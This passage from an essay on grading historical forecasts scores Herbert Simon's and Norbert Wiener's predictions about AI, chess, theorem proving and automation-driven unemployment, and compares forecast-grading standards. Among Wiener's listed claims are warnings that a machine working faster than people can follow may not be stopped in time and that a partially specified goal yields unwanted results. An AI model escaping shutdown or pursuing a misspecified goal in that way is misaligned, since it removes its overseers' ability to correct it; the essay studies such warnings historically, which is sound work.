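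Only 25 of the 458 predictions in Karnofsky's tables are difficult, concern technology and give a definite date. Of these, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous.

### Partial credit and baselines

The credit given to partial successes can change a hit rate a great deal, even when the predictions are precise. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and grades them a year later. It has graded 69 since 2018, marking 33 as hits, 13 as partial successes and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial successes earn no credit, 57% if they earn half credit and 67% if they earn full credit. For the ten predictions made in 2025, with two hits, five partial successes and three misses, the rates are 20%, 45% and 70%.

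A partial success in this scheme is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, for example by naming the wrong company or expecting too large a change. Predictions that came true after the deadline still count as misses. One 2023 prediction was that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened soon after the deadline. Graders of older predictions have to decide whether late ones deserve partial credit. Either way, they should also report the strict hit rate so that readers can see how much their rule adds to the score.

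A grader also needs a baseline, the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same predictions. If someone predicts a series of changes, the rule "nothing much changes" is right every time the forecaster is wrong. A forecaster who gets 44% of such predictions right scores lower than the rule, which gets 56%. According to the State of AI Report, predicting that nothing unusual happens "would score well and say nothing". Comparing the two scores is too harsh on the forecaster, because the rule could never have identified any of the changes that did occur.

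What informed people expected at the time would be a fairer baseline. Imagine that experts gave each of ten possible inventions a 20% chance, that a forecaster predicted all ten, and that five appeared. The experts expected two, so the forecaster saw something they had missed. The Brier scores depend on how confident the forecaster was:

| Forecast | Probability for each invention | Average Brier score |
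|---|---|---|
| "Nothing will change" | 0% | 0.50 |
| Experts at the time | 20% | 0.34 |
| Forecaster, if cautious | 50% | 0.25 |
| Forecaster, if confident | 90% | 0.41 |

A forecaster who gave each invention a 50% chance scores better than the experts, but one who gave the same inventions 90% scores worse. Karnofsky makes this distinction when discussing Kahn and Wiener. He thinks people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only because they were so sure of them.

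None of these studies has a baseline of this kind. Muehlhauser notes that grading Kahn and Wiener fairly would require a 1960s poll in which experts estimated the chances of the same 100 innovations. Without one, nobody can tell whether 45% was a good result.

### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky and Luu looked at overlapping evidence and reached opposite conclusions. Karnofsky calls the record of past futurists "fine". He considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, but admits that this is a judgment call because there is no clear benchmark. Luu thinks futurists have generally done poorly and accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding their results up.

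The studies disagree partly about facts. They mostly judged different people, and Asimov may have been a better forecaster than Kaku. The studies also disagree about what the volunteer panels that graded Kurzweil's predictions found.

Some of Arb's verdicts were also open to challenge. Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb first marked this correct because planes have autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein meant central control of every flight. Arb changed the verdict to ambiguous, though the reader still considered the prediction a complete miss.

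More of the disagreement is about standards. Karnofsky leaves ambiguous predictions and near misses out of the hit rate, while Luu leaves out only the ambiguous ones and counts near misses as wrong. Arb put ambiguous predictions and near misses in one category, so Asimov's hit rate under Luu's rule could be anywhere from 35% to 44%. Luu would also refuse to grade many statements that Arb marked as right, including Asimov's remark that the effects of pollution would become more apparent with time, because it only extends an existing trend.

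Luu accepts that even if near misses counted as wrong, the three writers would still score well above the futurists on Wikipedia's list. How near misses are scored therefore cannot explain most of the gap. The rest could arise because the writers forecast better or because Arb graded them more generously.

Karnofsky and Luu also mean different things by a good record, so a hit rate of 44% can support both their views. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether the failures of past futurists were a reason to ignore such claims. For that purpose, a forecaster who is right about half the time on hard questions is worth listening to. Luu was looking for methods that predict reliably, which rules out any that fail half the time.

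Finally, Karnofsky and Luu disagree about what the old record implies for forecasts made today. Karnofsky thinks the science fiction writers were mostly guessing, whereas recent forecasters of AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers, spent thousands of hours weighing arguments and practised estimating probabilities. He expects this work to make their forecasts more accurate. Luu replies that stating probabilities helps only if they come from a real understanding of the subject. In one model that Karnofsky relied on, the chance of AI that transforms society ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and Luu thinks the estimate of that price drop was little more than a guess. The hit rates of old predictions can't settle this disagreement, because the people who made them did not use the newer methods.

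A fairly easy experiment could settle the argument about grading. Luu could grade a random sample of Arb's 458 predictions without seeing the existing verdicts, and Arb's graders could do the same for the predictions in Kaku's book. If Luu's grades lowered Asimov's accuracy to around 10%, the two sides would differ mainly in their standards. If his accuracy stayed near 40%, Asimov was probably a better forecaster than the people on Wikipedia's list.

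## Scoring Simon's forecasts

Herbert Simon's reputation as a bad forecaster rests mainly on two sentences, one about chess and one about machines doing "any work". Between 1957 and 1966 he made about a dozen predictions that can be scored, and some of the least quoted ones came true.

### The four ten-year forecasts

Simon made the best-known forecasts on 14 November 1957, in a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version of the talk, credits the content to both men. The talk was about "ill-structured" problems, which nobody can reduce to numbers and a known procedure, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Simon argued that computers could solve them with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search but don't guarantee an answer. He admitted that very few such programs existed yet.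 His main example was the Logic Theorist, which he, Newell and Cliff Shaw had written to find proofs in symbolic logic.

He then said what he expected within ten years. The first three forecasts below follow the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), and the fourth follows Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, who give its full wording:

1. A digital computer will become "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
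2. A digital computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A digital computer will write music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

The deadline for Simon's four forecasts was 14 November 1967. He attached a condition only to the chess forecast and gave no probabilities. He based all four on recent programs and the speed of research, so they were likely to fail together if he was wrong about the speed.

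The predictions seemed bold at the time. *Letter to the Editor---Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) summarises the mathematician Richard Bellman's complaint to the journal that they were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

### Chess

No computer came near the championship by the deadline, when Mac Hack was still at club level. *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* (Horgan, 1996) reports that IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of a February 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. That was 39.5 years after the talk, so the timing ratio is 39.5 ÷ 10, or about 4.

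Simon made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing, so he was presumably forecasting a computer strong enough to win the world title, whether or not it was allowed to compete. This supports 1997 as the date the forecast came true, although Deep Blue's match that year was not for the title and a strict reading would count the forecast as still unfulfilled. The exception does not excuse the missed deadline.

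Crocker (1997) argued in an online discussion post, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that even 1997 was too early to count the forecast as fulfilled. He thought Deep Blue would probably have failed in the preliminary rounds of a championship, because its programmers had tuned it to beat one man. A grader who agrees could use December 2006 instead, when the program Deep Fritz beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, which would make the ratio 4.9.

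Simon also expected a different kind of program from Deep Blue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein explain that he wanted computers to learn the rules of thumb that experts use, while Deep Blue relied on speed. Joe Hoane, one of its programmers, said Deep Blue was not an artificial intelligence project "in any way".

Simon disputed this account in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), which pairs two articles with opposing views. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan attributed the result to brute calculation. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata replied that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since the 1996 match. That let it look less than one half-move (one player's turn) further ahead, yet grandmasters noticed a marked improvement. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement came from better chess knowledge.

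This explains the difference between the two matches well, but not the victory as a whole. Deep Blue examined at least 100 million positions a second, whereas Simon said that grandmasters seldom consider more than 100 possibilities. The forecast was only about "a digital computer", so how Deep Blue won does not affect the verdict, but its method does suggest that Simon misunderstood what winning would take.

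### An important new theorem

By November 1967 computers had proved many theorems, but nearly all were already known. The forecast's timing ratio depends on which later result a grader accepts:

| Candidate | Year | What the computer did | Weakest point | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's lemma | 1966 | Proved a small result about lattices, with human guidance | "Important" | Below 1 |
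| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | Checked the many cases in a proof that people had designed | "Discover" | 1.9 |
| Robbins conjecture | 1996 | Found the whole proof | "Important" | 3.9 |
| Local smoothing conjecture | 2026 | Found the whole proof | "Discover", if read strictly | 6.9 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 2026 | Found the proof with a mathematician | "Discover", if read strictly | 6.9 |

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It is famous, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken worked out how to prove it and used a computer to check cases. The Robbins conjecture is that a short list of rules proposed in the 1930s is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". William McCune's program found the proof by itself, but the result matters mainly to specialists.

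The theorems proved with AI in 2026 are clearly important. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A month later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

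If "discover" means that the computer must think of the theorem as well as prove it, none of the last four candidates qualifies, because people had stated all of them first. Simon seems to have used the word more broadly, since in the same talk he described the Logic Theorist as discovering *proofs*. According to *Dangerous Thoughts . . . And Machines With Big Ideas* (1991), a review of his autobiography, he also told the philosopher Bertrand Russell that the program's solutions to known theorems had involved "genuine 'discovery'".

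A generous grader should accept the Robbins proof, and a strict one should accept no proof before 2026. Both would mark the forecast wrong, because only SAM's lemma met the deadline, and counting it as "important" would make the word meaningless.

### Music

Simon thought the music forecast had come true. In a June 1994 interview with Omni magazine, he described playing several professional musicians records of the *Illiac Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, which Lejaren Hiller and others had composed with a computer at the University of Illinois. He didn't tell the musicians what the music was. They said they found it aesthetically interesting.

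Hiding the source was sensible, but the test was too easy. The forecast required critics to find "considerable" value, and a piece can be interesting without being very good. Simon said in the 1957 talk, just before making the forecast, that a competent judge already found the Illinois computer's music "aesthetically interesting", so the forecast had already come true by the standard he used in 1994.

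The strict version has no clear date, because nobody has said how many critics must agree. One candidate is 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program EMI for Bach. But an audience is not a panel of critics, and EMI was imitating a style people already admired. If 1997 counts, the timing ratio is about 4.

### Theories in psychology

The psychology forecast is the hardest to grade because of the words "most" and "qualitative statements". Few psychological theories have ever been computer programs, but a theory that describes memory as storing and retrieving information could count as a qualitative statement about what certain programs do.

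Even on this reading, Simon's forecast had not come true by 1967. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies was a likely early adopter of computer simulation, since one of its founders shared many of Simon's ideas. But Gigerenzer and Goldstein searched its annual reports and found few papers or symposia on the subject in the 1960s. As late as 1969 the centre used its computer to run experiments but not to simulate thinking. In 1965–66 the computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance.

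In 1973 Newell complained that psychologists mostly explained things by testing pairs of opposites, such as nature against nurture or conscious against unconscious. This is further evidence against the forecast, because theories of that kind are not programs on any reasonable reading.

The idea that thinking is a kind of computation spread after psychologists got personal computers in the late 1970s. If "psychology" means only cognitive psychology, the forecast came true in about 1980, with a ratio of a little over 2, but it has probably never come true if the word also covers the study of personality, social behaviour and mental illness.

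### How Simon and Newell defended the forecasts

Simon told Omni that everything except chess had happened within the ten years, though he allowed that people could "quibble" about the word "most". When the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed him in 1998 to ask for the source of the chess forecast, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

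Simon's score of three out of four depends on looser wording than his original forecasts used. By 1994, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" had become the proof of a "significant" theorem, with no mention of discovery or newness, and "considerable aesthetic value" had become "aesthetic interest". He didn't name the theorem.

Simon also contradicted himself about psychology. In letters to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he agreed that psychologists had been slow to adopt the new approach because computers were so hard to use. He added that even in his own department, which had money for simulation from about 1961, most of the younger staff "did not become believers". His explanation is convincing, but it implies that the forecast did not come true on time.

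Three years before Deep Blue's victory, Simon said his chess forecast had been "off by a factor of four" and that it would take 40 years instead of 10. Counting from 1957, that gives 1997, so his revised forecast was almost exactly right. He offered what he called an alibi for the original error, that he had expected a huge increase in effort which never came.

This excuse has some support. The first tournament for chess programs was not held until 1970, according to one of its organisers in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013). But ChessBase lists Turing, Shannon, McCarthy, Newell and Simon among the early contributors to computer chess, so talented people did work on the problem. Simon had also given the speed of research as a reason for his forecasts, so misjudging that speed would be part of his mistake rather than an excuse for it.

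More effort would probably not have been enough anyway. If computing power doubled every two years, it doubled 15 times between 1967 and 1997, a factor of 2¹⁵ = 32,768. A computer built in 1967 for the same money as Deep Blue would have examined about 3,000 positions a second instead of 100 million. Simon and Munakata estimated that Deep Blue had to consider four or five continuations at each half-move. Since 4.5⁷ is about 37,000, the 1967 machine would have looked ahead about seven fewer half-moves. Making up the difference would have required better chess knowledge, which nobody in 1967 knew how to supply.

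Simon and Newell's reply to Bellman was bolder than these later defences. Bellman had objected that they said machines "think", "learn" and "create" without defining those words. They answered that they meant the words exactly as people use them about humans. Their answer makes the forecasts easier to grade because it rules out the excuse that they were using the words in a weaker technical sense.

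### Machines that can do everything

Simon's claim that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" by 1980 was wrong. The best defence is that he expected the workplace to change only "somewhat", so he may not have had human-level AI in mind. Langlois quotes two other passages from the same 1960 chapter that weaken this defence. Simon wrote that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He also wrote that duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was "not far off", and that it would be surprising if nobody managed it within the next decade.

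Simon seems to have expected something close to human-level AI, and his modest expectations about the workplace came from his economics. A charitable grader could limit the claim to jobs in organisations and allow it to come true 50% late, in 1990, but the claim would still fail. Machines still cannot do every job in 2026, so the timing ratio is at least 66 ÷ 20 = 3.3.

The prediction about the brain had a deadline of 1970, and its wording suggests a probability. If saying that a failure "would be surprising" means a 90% chance of success, the Brier score is 0.81. Langlois thinks whether anyone has duplicated the brain's abilities depends on what counts as duplicating. A grader who thinks the AI models of the mid-2020s have duplicated them would give a ratio of about 6.5.

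The 1960 chapter also helps set a deadline for the vaguest claim in the 1957 talk, that the range of problems machines could handle would match that of the human mind "in a visible future". In the chapter, Simon expected machines to be capable of any work by 1980. It is reasonable to apply the same deadline to the 1957 claim, in which case the claim failed.

The claim, though, is about the *range* of problems machines can handle, not how well they handle them. Read generously, it is now nearly true for problems that people can put in writing, since the same model can draft a sick-leave policy and help prove a theorem. That took about 68 years instead of 23, a ratio of 3. On a strict reading with no inferred deadline, the claim is unresolved. Simon never withdrew it. In 1983 he told Staples, for *Computer intelligence*, that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers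 to do.

### Jobs and wages

According to a letter in The New York Review of Books, Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. He thought computers would become thinking machines but would not cause mass unemployment. Wiener had predicted mass unemployment for the 1950s, and Brozen (1966), in *Automation*, pointed out that it had not happened. In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, Simon included the economists Robert Heilbroner and Ben Seligman among the "criers of alarm" who still expected it.

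Simon's 1965 book gives a simple argument about wages, which Digitopoly sets out. Suppose that producing one unit of output takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital, that the hourly wage is *w*, and that the interest rate is *r*. If the output sells for 1 and competition removes any extra profit, then:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

A better technique reduces *a* or *b*. If the interest rate stays the same, the wage has to rise to make the two sides equal again. Some made-up numbers show this, and also the exception that Simon recognised:

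| Situation | Labour (*a*) | Capital (*b*) | Interest (*r*) | Wage (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Less labour needed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Less capital needed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% | 1.01 |
| Less labour, more capital, higher interest | 0.45 | 0.52 | 20% | 0.84 |

In the last row, the new machines need so much capital that it becomes scarce and interest rates jump, so wages fall. Simon thought this was the only way technology could lower real wages. In a comment on the Digitopoly article, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming the supply of capital cannot expand freely. Simon's model also treats all workers as identical, so it can't show which workers lose.

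Employment has mostly gone as Simon expected. American unemployment reached 7% at one point in the early 1960s (Akst, 2013, *Automation Anxiety*) and was below 4% when Simon defended his view in May 1966. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026) gives a rate of 4.0% for November 2026. The rate rose and fell many times in between, but automation has not produced the permanent mass unemployment that the alarmists feared. Simon said he was concerned with his own generation and his children's. He was born in 1916, so a grader could set the deadline at about 2010 and mark the forecast right.

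The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Akst reports that the share of American men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%, partly because of early retirement. He also cites a finding that men's median earnings fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for men who had not finished high school. These figures show that many workers could lose out without mass unemployment, but they don't measure the effect of automation alone, because trade and other changes contributed.

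Workers' share of income has fallen too. In Simon's model that share is *w* × *a*, which equals 1 − (1 + *r*) × *b*, so it falls only if production uses more capital or capital becomes more expensive. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. A smaller share doesn't mean lower wages, but it is a reason to keep checking Simon's exception.

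The employment forecast deserves only modest credit for difficulty. A presidential commission reached much the same conclusion in 1966, and the sociologist Daniel Bell had called predictions of a jobless population "silly" ten years earlier.

Simon did worse when he gave numbers. In his 1966 letter he expected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. Akst takes these to be family incomes in 1966 dollars and says the second would be more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars. The actual average for 2006 was less than half Simon's forecast. His figures double in 20 years, which requires growth of about 3.5% a year. He did not foresee that middle-class incomes would stagnate.

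### The firm of 1985

The 1960 chapter predicted what a company would look like in 1985. Simon expected machines to take over routine work, leaving people with repairs, management, design, personal service and the tasks that were still hard to automate. As automation advanced, more people would move into design, management and service. He thought managers would spend less time supervising, and that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

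Langlois considers this an early description of the service economy. *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001* says in its bibliography that Simon was wrong about the long-term effects of computers, "but everyone was". Langlois is right about the direction, though much of the change came after 1985. By Akst's figures, American manufacturing lost 6.3 million jobs, or 36%, between January 1990 and January 2010.

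The chapter's best prediction was that machines would take longer to replace people's eyes, hands and legs than their problem-solving, an idea the roboticist Hans Moravec made famous in 1988. The prediction still fits a world in which AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but no robot can do a plumber's job. It deserves a high difficulty rating because most people would probably have guessed the opposite when it was made.

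Simon's explanation for why people would keep their jobs is harder to give him credit for. He argued from comparative advantage that employing people would be profitable even when machines could do everything. By 1985 machines could not do everything, and people kept many jobs because no machine could replace them. That condition still has not been met, so this part of his argument remains untested.

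On a strict reading, Simon got none of the four ten-year forecasts right. A generous reading gives him one, for music, and that one was already true when he made it. His record improves a good deal once a grader adds the predictions about work. The table gives timing ratios only for predictions that something would happen by a certain date:

| Claim | Strict reading | Generous reading | Verdict | Timing ratio |
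|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion by 1967 | Holds the title: not met | Beats the champion in a match: 1997 | Wrong | 4.0 (generous) |
| Important new theorem by 1967 | Undoubtedly important: 2026 | Robbins conjecture: 1996 | Wrong | 6.9 strict, 3.9 generous |
| Music of considerable value by 1967 | Critics accept it: perhaps 1997 | Musicians find it interesting: before the talk | Wrong if strict, trivial if generous | About 4 (strict) |
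| Most psychological theories as programs by 1967 | All of psychology: not met | Cognitive psychology: about 1980 | Wrong | At least 6.9 strict, about 2 generous |
| Machines match the mind's range "in a visible future" | As capable as people: not met | Can attempt most written problems: mid-2020s | Unresolved, or wrong with a 1980 deadline | At least 3 strict, about 3 generous |
| Machines capable of "any work" by 1980 | Every job: not met | Every job in an organisation: not met | Wrong | At least 3.3 |
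| Brain's problem-solving duplicated by 1970 | Fully duplicated: not met | Today's models count: mid-2020s | Wrong | At least 6.6 strict, about 6.5 generous |
| Eyes, hands and legs harder to replace than problem-solving | Met | Met | Right | – |
| No mass unemployment from automation | Met, but many men left the labour force | Met | Right | – |
| Average income of $28,000 in 2006 | Under half the forecast | Incomes rose, but too slowly | Wrong | – |
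| Work shifts to service, repair, design and management by 1985 | Partly met by 1985 | Met | Mostly right | About 1 (generous) |
| People keep jobs even if machines can do everything | Condition not met | Condition not met | Untested | – |

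## Scoring Wiener's warnings

Norbert Wiener wrote about automation from 1947 until his death in 1964, and he often put a forecast, a condition and a piece of moral advice in the same paragraph. A grader has to separate them before scoring anything. These eight claims include most of what later readers have praised or blamed him for:

1. Automatic factories will come into their own within ten to twenty years (1950). Forecast.
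2. They will cause worse unemployment than the 1930s did (1949 and 1950). Forecast, with conditions.
3. Once machines have taken over routine judgment, the average person will have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for (1948). Conditional prediction.
4. A machine could play chess as well as the vast majority of people (1948). Forecast without a date.
5. Machines that learn can outplay the people who made them (1960). Forecast without a date, though partly a report of something that had already happened.
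6. If a machine works faster than we can follow, we may not know when to turn it off until it is too late (1960). Conditional prediction.
7. If people tell a machine only part of what they want, it will give them results they don't want (1960, with earlier versions). Conditional prediction.
8. People should make sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire (1960). Advice.

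The list leaves out Wiener's fear that machines would come to dominate people, because he never described an event that would show it had happened. He also changed his mind about it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener considered a machine for governing that a reviewer had imagined, and denied that it might take control by itself. He thought the real danger was that some people would use such machines to control the rest. But in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that the dominance of the machine "comes nearer and nearer" as machines become more capable. The fear was also conditional. When U.S. News & World Report asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said they might if people did not take "a realistic attitude".

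### The unemployment passage

*The Human Use of Human Beings* describes a future car factory in which a computer reads instruments such as photoelectric cells, operates the tools and corrects its own errors. Wiener gives a "rough estimate" that such equipment will take ten to twenty years to come into its own, and adds that dates are largely an economic matter on which he is not an expert. He then calls the automatic machine "the precise economic equivalent of slave labor" and argues that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He therefore finds it "perfectly clear" that there will be unemployment beside which the depression of the 1930s "will seem a pleasant joke".

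The first edition contained both the estimate and the comparison. The Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported them on 18 August 1950, three days before publication, in an article reproduced on the website Afflictor. The deadline is counted from that edition and is therefore August 1970, even though Wiener repeated the estimate unchanged in the 1954 reprint.

In the book, Wiener gives a date for the machines but not for the unemployment. He had connected the two a year earlier in a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. In the letter, available online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, he guessed that a crisis was "bound to arise" within about ten to twenty years, whatever else happened. That puts the crisis between about 1959 and 1969.

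Wiener attached two conditions. The first was war, which would speed everything up. A war with "a major power like Russia" would bring the automatic age within five years, according to the book, and large-scale unemployment within two, according to the letter. American troops were already fighting in Korea when the book came out, but in 1954, after the armistice, Wiener still wrote of a great war as a future possibility, so he evidently did not think Korea qualified. A grader who counted Korea would set an earlier deadline, and the forecast would fail sooner.

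The second condition was that society would leave the machines to the market. Wiener told Reuther that the unemployment would be disastrous "in the hands of the present industrial set-up". He made the same point in a 1949 essay for the New York Times. The newspaper first introduced the essay to its readers in Markoff (2013). Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* prints an extract in which Wiener warns of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if factories combine the new machines with their existing way of valuing people.

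Because of this condition, his defenders could argue that society changed course in time and the warning was never tested. There is little evidence that society did so. Wiener's contacts with union leaders never led to the planning he wanted. By 1954 he had met business managers who seemed aware of the danger, and he felt less pessimistic, but awareness alone does not amount to a change of course. American firms remained free to automate whenever it was profitable. Unemployment insurance and public spending softened recessions, but both were already in place when he wrote. The condition held, so a grader can score the forecast.

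Wiener's prediction of mass unemployment failed by a wide margin. American unemployment peaked at about 7% in the early 1960s, compared with 20% or more in the Depression. Allowing 50% more time, until 1980, does not change the result. Even the pandemic peak of just under 15% in April 2020 was below Depression levels, and automation did not cause it. Bailey writes in *Were the Luddites right* that the mass unemployment "did not occur", although he misdates Wiener's letter to 1948. Shalizi gives the same verdict more gently in *Norbert Wiener (1894--1964)*, adding that nobody is entirely successful as a prophet.

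Wiener thought his prediction was coming true. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, dated August 1963, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural" and had become "a very vital difficulty of modern society". Many people agreed with him during the automation scare that Akst describes, but unemployment in 1963 was far lower than in the 1930s.

Wiener's wording makes the forecast's probability hard to judge. He called the date a guess but said the crisis was "bound to" happen. If the forecast is scored as a miss, a grader who reads it as 60% gives him a Brier score of 0.36, and one who reads it as 90% gives him 0.81.

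### Why the automatic factory was late

The factory forecast failed too. It should not count as a wholly separate mistake, because the unemployment was supposed to come from the factories.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener explained why he expected factories without workers so soon. He thought they needed only the kind of effort that engineers had put into radar during the Second World War. Radar had taken about two years to become effective on the battlefield. He treated automation as a job for a large team of engineers using existing ideas.

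Arthur Samuel was an IBM researcher who wrote one of the first programs to learn a game. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) judged that Wiener had been "rather far from the mark". He explained that Wiener, like most people in the early 1950s, had not appreciated how hard it would be to connect a computer to the physical world. Even the most menial factory jobs depend on vision, and nobody understood how difficult it would be to copy. Wiener had written in his book that the problem of giving machines sense organs was "already effectively solved". That was true of thermometers, whose readings a computer can use directly, but not of the vision needed to find a particular bolt in a bin of parts.

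Samuel considered the automatic factory "still not fully realized" in 1981, so the forecast fails even if we allow it to be 50% late. Car assembly lines still employ people in 2026, so the timing ratio is at least 76 ÷ 20 = 3.8.

Samuel thought Wiener had expected too little of machines in office work. In the paper Samuel was reviewing, Wiener had doubted that machines were close to transcribing speech, translating languages or doing the work of file clerks and librarians without human help. Samuel counted this as a mistake because computers had succeeded at storing and processing information. The criticism is only partly fair, since reliable transcription and translation were still decades away when Samuel wrote. Samuel also thought computers would have displaced more office workers than factory workers if demand for data processing had not grown so fast.

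Samuel's drafts contradict each other about Wiener's larger argument. In one passage he calls Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", and in another he calls Wiener's assessment of how automatic factories would affect society "still valid". Anyone citing Samuel as evidence should quote both passages.

### The 2013 dispute

In *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* (2013), Jonah Sinick examined Wiener's predictions for a MIRI project about whether people can usefully plan for AI. Sinick concluded that the predictions looked naive, at least in hindsight. Unemployment was around 6% when Wiener was writing and around 7% in later decades, and Sinick thought that even this small rise might have come from companies moving work abroad.

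He blamed Wiener for relying on one argument that felt strong and for ignoring economics. He illustrated the missing economics with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce 10 of each. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same workers can produce 15 of each. Some of them move from hot dogs to buns, everyone stays employed, and there is more to eat.

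A commenter whom Sinick calls buybuydavis objected that the unemployment rate was the wrong measure, because the share of American men working or looking for work had fallen from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. Sinick replied that more men were now students, that men lived longer after retirement, and that far more women had jobs, which reduced the pressure on their husbands to work. The same commenter pointed out that horses were once productive workers and are now mostly pets. The horse comparison is a better objection to the hot dog example, which assumes that displaced workers can always do something else worth paying for.

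Other commenters denied that events had refuted Wiener. One argued that machines had so far devalued mainly human limbs, not the brain. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and frequent writer on AI, thought Wiener had in mind machines that could do any job a person of average intelligence could do. If such machines cost less to run than the minimum wage, a great many people would lose their jobs, and the adjustments in Sinick's example would not help them. Wei Dai found no timescale in Wiener's warnings, and thought that a few letters to union officials hardly showed urgency. If Wiener had expected these machines soon, he was wrong about AI, not economics.

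Wiener's texts support Wei Dai on one important sentence. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener wrote that "taking the second revolution as accomplished", the average person "of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell. Sinick took the sentence from a secondary paper, which cut the opening words and used "until" to join the rest to an earlier sentence about machines devaluing the brain. This removed the condition from Wiener's prediction, which applies only once the revolution is complete, and it is not complete yet.

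Sinick doubted that Wiener meant human-level AI even here, because Wiener expected skilled scientists and administrators to keep their value. But a machine could match the average person without matching these specialists, so Wiener's exception for them fits Wei Dai's reading too.

In the depression passage, however, Wiener was predicting a depression caused by machines far less capable than an average person. He was writing about machines that make judgments "of a low level". He could not see them coming into use in the corner grocery or the corner garage, and thought that changing weather and varied crops would partly protect farm labourers. According to Afflictor's *If We Can Do Anything In A Clear And Intelligible Way*, he expected in the 1949 essay that machines would take over tasks that people can do in a clear and intelligible way.

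In both the book and the letter to Reuther, Wiener also gave the timescale that Wei Dai could not find. In the letter he called the replacement of workers a "very pressing menace" and said it was why he had refused to advise a large company on automation. In the 1963 preface he announced that the problem had arrived, so he was not waiting for machines with average human intelligence. The preface also rules out the possibility that he had stopped worrying or had never thought the problem urgent. His 1960 article on the consequences of automation might suggest either, because, as Wei Dai noted elsewhere, it did not mention unemployment.

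Sinick was therefore right about the depression, and Wei Dai was right about the sentence from *Cybernetics*. They were grading different claims, so the list above separates the two claims.

Figures for 2026 still do not support the depression forecast. American unemployment was only 4.0% in November. Employees' share of national income has fallen to 49.6%, as Wiener feared, but it would be far below half if the average person had nothing to sell.

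Wiener's biographers, Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman, argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) that the trend was moving toward what he predicted, citing research that computers and robots had begun to destroy jobs faster than they created them. Unemployment has since fallen from about 5% to 4%. But a good labour market now does not disprove Wiener's prediction, which was conditional on a revolution that has not yet been accomplished. Graders could adopt Wei Dai's test and count the revolution as accomplished when machines can do any job an average person could do, for less than the minimum wage. They should choose a definition now, so that they aren't tempted to adjust it once they know the outcome.

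### The technical claims

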